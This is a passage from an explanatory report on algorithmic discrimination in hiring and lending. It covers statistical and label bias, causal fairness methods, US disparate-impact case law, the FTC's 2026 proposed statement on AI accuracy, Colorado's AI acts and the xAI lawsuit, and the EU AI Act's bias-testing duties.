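A rule that both groups must get the better job at the same rate always breaks the cycle in some versions of the model, but not in all. With the numbers above, if B is a small enough minority, employers may meet the rule by giving the job to many B workers who failed the test. Training then raises a B worker's chance of getting the job by only 35 percentage points, and the share of B workers who train falls from 40% to 28%. Coate and Loury suggest that rewarding workers directly for advancing would be more reliable.

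Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2021) created statistical discrimination in laboratory experiments and paid firms a subsidy for hiring the disfavoured workers. The subsidies almost eliminated discriminatory hiring, but it mostly returned to its original level after the subsidies ended, partly because beliefs were slow to change. Longer subsidies had somewhat more lasting effects. The experiments used simple artificial markets, so the results are better evidence that such beliefs can persist than of how long a real policy would need to run.

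### False beliefs that look accurate

The defence that an employer is only following the statistics assumes that those statistics are right. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, study employers whose beliefs about a group are wrong because they rely on stereotypes or lack information. Economists have usually attributed discrimination to either dislike of a group or accurate beliefs about it. Bohren and colleagues reviewed papers published in ten economics journals between 1990 and 2018 and found that fewer than 7% accounted for inaccurate beliefs.

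We can't tell from hiring decisions alone which explanation is right. Three employers who know only that an applicant has passed one trial could make the same decisions for different reasons. The first two require a 75% chance of good work. The first correctly believes that the base rates are 40% for A and 20% for B, so it hires the applicant from A, at 86%, and rejects the one from B, at 69%. The second wrongly puts B's base rate at 10%, so it estimates that applicant's chance at 50% and also rejects them. The third believes that the groups are equal and requires 75% from applicants from A, but it dislikes B and rejects the applicant from B because it demands near certainty from that group.

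Data on how workers actually perform may not reveal why an employer favors one group. If the two groups perform equally well, a researcher may conclude that the employer is prejudiced when it is only misinformed. If they perform differently, the researcher may mistake the employer's false belief for an accurate one. The employer in World 2 that trusts its files is misinformed, and it hires exactly as it would in World 1. It may never discover the mistake, because it doesn't hire the people who would prove it wrong.

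Bohren and colleagues recommend asking employers what they believe and comparing the answers with the true figures. Researchers can also give employers the true figures and see whether their decisions change. If an employer keeps rejecting B after learning that the groups are equal, missing information was not the only reason for the rejections.

### Acceptable and unacceptable paths

Causal fairness methods try to divide a gap according to how it arose. The analyst draws a diagram of what influences what, then asks how the outcome would change if group membership affected it only through certain paths. Suppose 60% of A and 40% of B hold a certificate, and a firm hires at these rates:

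| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With a certificate | 70% | 60% |
| Without a certificate | 20% | 10% |
| Everyone | 50% | 30% |

If B's applicants kept their own certificates but the firm treated them as it treats A's, it would hire 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20% = 40% of them. So ten points of the gap come from the firm's treatment of people with the same qualifications, and the other ten come from the difference in certificates. This split depends on the diagram, and may be wrong if some unrecorded skill affects both who gets a certificate and who gets hired.

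Even if the diagram is right, someone has to decide which paths are acceptable. Teaching notes from the University of Toronto give an example where students' ages influence their choice of major, which determines their maths course, which affects their physics grades. Grades then differ by age, but changing a student's age while holding the major fixed would leave the grade the same. The notes treat this gap as uncontroversial because it arises through the students' own choices.

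Certificates are harder to classify. If people in B could have taken the course but preferred something else, many would say that the firm is responsible for only ten points of the gap. If B's schools never offered the course, some would count all 20 points as unfair, though they might disagree about whether the firm or the government should fix it. The hiring data are the same in both cases. Investigators could find out what the schools offered, but that wouldn't settle how much a firm owes people whose schools didn't offer the course.

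Whether to adjust for criminal records when comparing the decisions of New York's bail judges is a choice of the same kind.

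## Legal rules on correcting group disparities

A judge has to decide a case even when the evidence doesn't show whether a gap between groups is real or a product of distorted data. The outcome then depends on which side had the burden of proof. US employment law puts part of this burden on the worker and part on the employer.

### Accurate statistics as a defence

In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a Los Angeles utility that took larger pension contributions from women than from men because women live longer on average. Both sides agreed on the difference in lifespan, but the Court reasoned that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 protects individuals, and that many women die younger than the average man.

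So if A and B are races, an employer that openly hires certificate holders only from A breaks the law, even in World 1. Lawyers call this *disparate treatment*. The law makes narrow exceptions for sex, but they don't cover an employer that merely finds sex a useful predictor.

Most screening software doesn't openly use race or sex, so the more relevant doctrine is usually *disparate impact*, which covers a rule that appears neutral but falls more heavily on a protected group. It comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). A North Carolina power company required a high-school diploma for its better jobs when 34% of the state's white men had one, compared with 12% of its black men. These figures were accurate, and segregated schools accounted for much of the difference. But white employees hired before the rule were doing the work well without diplomas. The company lost because it couldn't show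 that the diploma measured ability to do the job.

### Who has to prove what

Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. A case has up to three stages:

1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparity. The four-fifths rule is a common rough guide here, though courts also look at statistical significance.
2. The employer must then prove that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
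3. If it succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an alternative that would serve its needs with less disparity.

Suppose the employer's software never sees anyone's group, but its use of home addresses leads it to recommend every certificate holder in A and none in B. A rejected applicant from B can easily meet the first stage. At the second, the employer produces its files. Measured against them, the software makes 300 errors, while hiring certificate holders from both groups would produce 400. This evidence is the same in both worlds. If the court accepts the files as a measure of good work, the applicant loses this stage even in World 2. The employer may lose even in World 1 if the court instead requires proof that the managers' ratings are sound.

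Courts have a basis for insisting that employers justify the performance measures they use to validate hiring tests. In *Albemarle Paper v. Moody* (1975), a paper mill defended its tests by comparing employees' scores with their supervisors' rankings. The Supreme Court found this evidence inadequate, partly because nobody could tell what the supervisors had been judging. Under federal guidelines from 1978, employers should also check whether the measure of job performance is itself unfair to some group. Such unfairness is label bias, and a vendor that reports only how well its software predicts past ratings hasn't addressed it.

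The third stage can bring in evidence that the files lack. Take the job trial from the previous section, which 90% of good workers and 10% of poor workers pass. If the employer gave it to all certificate holders and hired those who passed, it would hire 37% of A in both worlds, and 21% of B in World 1 and 37% of B in World 2. It would make 100 errors in total in each world, compared with 300 or 500 for the software. In World 1 the trial would still fail the four-fifths rule, since 21 is 57% of 37. But the disparity would be much smaller than before, and the employer would have a strong defence for what remained. This assumes that the trial works equally well for both groups, and a court would also consider its cost.

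Disparate-impact doctrine therefore doesn't require anyone to establish the true base rates. A court can find a practice unlawful if the group difference it measures is real but irrelevant to the job, as in *Griggs*, but a real difference in job performance can justify a practice.

### Why correcting scores can be illegal

An employer that responds to a disparity by giving B a lower cut-off in hiring is probably breaking the law. During the 1980s the US Employment Service reported many applicants' aptitude scores as percentiles within their own racial group, so a black and a white applicant with different raw scores could get the same percentile. Congress banned this in 1991. Employers may not adjust scores on employment-related tests, or use different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

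The ban has no exception for adjustments that make scores more accurate. In World 2, raising the scores of B's certificate holders from 40% to 80% would correct an error, but the statute covers that change just as it covers one made purely to equalise hiring. Hardt and colleagues' method, which sets a separate cut-off for each group, is close to what Congress prohibited. It is uncertain whether software that ranks CVs counts as a "test".

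Discarding the results is risky too. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven threw out the results of promotion exams taken by 118 firefighters because white candidates had done much better than black ones and the city feared a disparate impact suit. The Supreme Court ruled that this was racial discrimination. An employer needs a "strong basis in evidence" that it would lose such a suit before it throws out results for this reason, and a statistical gap alone isn't enough. But the Court accepted that employers may consider fairness to every group while designing a test.

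The timing and form of a correction therefore matter. Replacing a bad label, as Obermeyer and colleagues did when they trained on illness instead of cost, applies the same formula to everyone and is probably the safest option. Reweighting the training data by group is harder to classify. The finished model might not use group membership, but the developer used it to build the model, and the courts haven't settled how the law treats that.

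### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, and other federal agencies said that software could discriminate because of its data. The Department of Justice's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights* (2024) lists datasets that "incorporate historical bias" among the possible causes.

A year later, President Trump issued Executive Order 14281, which ordered agencies to give disparate impact enforcement low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which investigates complaints under Title VII, told its staff to close pending disparate impact charges by the end of September 2025. In December the Justice Department repealed its disparate impact rules for organisations that receive federal money.

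In lending, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency stopped examining national banks for disparate impact in July 2025. In November, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau began a rulemaking to remove disparate impact from its regulations under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. However, the Fair Housing Act also covers home loans, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it allows disparate impact claims.

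An executive order can't repeal a statute, so Title VII still contains the three stages and workers can still sue. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties organisation, points to *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a federal court in California allowed disparate impact claims to proceed against a maker of screening software. The plaintiff had applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's tools without success. The ruling doesn't establish that the software discriminated. But the federal investigators who could demand an employer's data at no cost to the applicant are largely gone. Their absence matters a good deal when the crucial evidence is outside the ordinary records.

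### Colorado's two laws

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, SB 24-205. It would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", including unintended differences in impact. In December 2025, President Trump singled out the law in Executive Order 14365, saying it might "force AI models to produce false results" to avoid such differences. The order also directed the FTC to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs".

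The phrase had a precedent in Executive Order 14319, which in July 2025 barred federal agencies from buying models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas", with image errors like Gemini's as an example. Those images contradicted known history, but there is usually no comparable fact against which to check a hiring or lending prediction.

Colorado repealed and replaced its AI Act on May 14, 2026, according to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026). The old law never took effect. The new one, SB 26-189, takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Zweifel-Keegan describes it as narrower in *A view from DC* (2026).

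*科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, sets out the main terms of Colorado's new AI act. A company must tell people before it uses automated technology in an important decision about them, such as one on a job or a loan. If the decision goes against them, the company has 30 days to explain the decision and the technology's part in it. They can ask for a human review and correct wrong personal data. If someone wins a discrimination case under existing state law, the developer and the company that used the software share liability according to fault. Only the state attorney general can enforce the new act itself.

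These rights help with errors that an individual can see. An applicant can correct a wrong date or add a missing certificate. But a worker in B whose manager overlooked her good work would have to show that the rating was "incorrect". She cannot know that managers also overlooked many other good workers in B.

The attorney general's office published interim draft rules on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and any obligation to follow them. The privacy group EPIC and two other consumer organisations wanted stricter rules.

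### The FTC's proposed statement

The FTC released its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* on July 1, 2026, in response to the December order. The statement interprets Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive practices. Under Section 5, a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material.

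The FTC argues that consumers expect AI products to give the most accurate output the technology can manage, because companies advertise them as tools for solving users' problems. A company that deliberately steers the output towards some other goal without telling consumers may therefore be deceiving them. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* quotes the FTC's example of a developer that secretly trains a model to distort factual answers to correct "historical injustices". Ordinary mistakes, or hallucinations, are not deceptive in themselves.

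The FTC holds that steering can break federal law "even if the deceptive steering is done in an effort to comply" with a state's rules, in a passage reprinted in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). In a footnote quoted in PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), it names Colorado's revised act, which it says "poses many of the same concerns" as the old one. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) also maintains that federal rules implicitly override a state law wherever the two conflict, which lawyers call preemption.

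Companies can avoid this problem by disclosing what they are doing. The disclosure has to be prominent enough to change what users expect, so a line in the terms of service is not sufficient.

The public comment period closed on July 31. The Federal Register still listed the statement as a proposal at the end of August, and no final version seems to have appeared since. Even a final version would only state how the FTC interprets an existing law, and courts could disagree.

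### Objections, and how the FTC might reply

The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026), joined by eight other groups, objects that the FTC cites no case in which complying with a civil rights or state AI law deceived a consumer. The ACLU adds that refusing someone a job or a flat is conduct, not speech, so a ban on discriminatory decisions doesn't force anyone to state a falsehood. It also thinks consumers can reasonably expect AI products to obey anti-discrimination law, so compliance wouldn't surprise them.

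Lawyers have concentrated on preemption. Moriarty, a former FTC adviser, observes in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026) that a company could obey both federal law and Colorado's by disclosing that it had followed Colorado's. That leaves the FTC with the weaker argument that state law is an obstacle to the purposes of federal law. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, called that doctrine incoherent when he was Virginia's solicitor general.

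Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) says the FTC would probably answer the complaint that it is policing opinions by saying that it polices only misleading commercial claims, which the First Amendment doesn't protect. On preemption, the FTC could argue that laws like Colorado's push developers into changes that are hard to disclose fully. The law firm also expects companies to complain that the FTC hasn't clearly defined "accuracy" or "ideological objectives". ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) argues that the FTC misunderstands how developers build AI systems and what "accurate" means for them.

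A hiring vendor that disclosed to employers that it had raised the scores of one racial group would avoid deceiving them, but it would also give them written evidence of an adjustment that Title VII forbids.

### Accurate compared with what?

The FTC's theory works well for a question such as how many chief executives are women, because a chatbot that secretly changed the published figure would mislead the user. It also works in World 1, where an employer that paid for the best available prediction of good work could fairly complain if the vendor had quietly moved the scores towards equality.

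In World 2 the same adjustment makes the scores more accurate, and the unadjusted software is the inaccurate product. The files alone can't show whether a vendor that trains on them unchanged or one that corrects them is giving the customer what it asked for. But because the FTC's concern is deliberate steering, only the vendor that corrects them looks suspect. Calling the uncorrected output truthful assumes that the managers' ratings were right.

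Some of the replies make the opposite assumption. The ACLU argues that civil rights laws help make outputs more accurate, and gives the example of a LinkedIn algorithm that favoured men because they hunted for jobs more aggressively, not because they were better qualified. That is a good example of a bad proxy, but it doesn't show that every gap comes from one. In World 1, pressure to equalise hiring would make the predictions worse. The ACLU also mentions that minorities are overrepresented in criminal records. As the evidence on arrests showed, these records probably exaggerate the racial gap in drug offending and understate the gap in robbery.

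The Lawyers' Committee describes a tenant-screening system that accepts white applicants and rejects "similarly situated" black ones, and finds it bizarre to call fixing that system deceptive. The Committee is surely right if these applicants are equally likely to pay the rent, but that is usually what is in dispute.

A more defensible rule would apply equally to vendors that advertise accuracy and vendors that have changed their scores to remove a gap. Both should be able to say what record they measured accuracy against and why that record is reliable for each group. Neither the FTC's proposal nor Colorado's new act clearly requires this.

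### xAI's suit against Colorado

Elon Musk's company xAI, maker of the Grok chatbot, sued Colorado's attorney general over the original law on April 9, 2026. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, xAI mainly complained that the law would make developers give up the objective search for truth and promote the state's views on matters such as racial justice. It also objected that the law exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

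The federal government joined the case on xAI's side on April 24. It argued that disparities are inevitable, that companies facing liability will adjust their systems to remove them, and that "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance". The claim that disparities are inevitable is sound whenever base rates differ. The claim that companies will adjust their systems to remove them is a prediction, and a company could also respond by finding a better label or a better test. This prediction is essentially the worry behind *Ricci*, that fear of a disparate impact claim leads to decisions by race.

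No court has ruled on any of this. On April 27 a magistrate judge granted a stay that Colorado had agreed to. It bars the attorney general from enforcing the old law, or any replacement passed in the same legislative session, over violations that occur before the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction or within 14 days after the ruling. xAI has until 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules to make that request, and the docket showed none by mid-November. SB 26-189 can therefore take effect on January 1 while the order still prevents the state from enforcing it. The order's wording doesn't limit the stay to enforcement against xAI.

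### Europe's duty to look for bias

The EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000 also shifts the burden of proof. Once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none. The employer can justify a neutral rule with unequal effects by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers high-risk systems, including those for hiring and for scoring people's credit. Even if no one has complained, developers must examine their training, validation and test data for biases likely to harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must also be representative enough for the system's purpose and, as far as possible, free of errors.

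The article doesn't specify what correct data should look like. A developer who examined the employer's files would notice the gap between A and B but would still have to find out whether the ratings were right. Still, the act treats data quality as something to investigate, whereas the FTC's proposal largely assumes the data are sound.

To look for bias against an ethnic group, a developer needs to know who belongs to it, and EU privacy law normally forbids companies to process such data. Article 10 makes an exception where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias in a high-risk system. The developer must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. It must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The exception covers specially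 protected data, such as ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age aren't in this category, so ordinary privacy rules apply to them. US lenders face a similar obstacle, because federal rules generally forbid them to ask applicants about race except for certain loans, chiefly mortgages.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the start to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The Commission had also proposed letting developers and users of other AI systems process sensitive data to correct bias, under a looser test of necessity, but the negotiators restored the stricter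 test.
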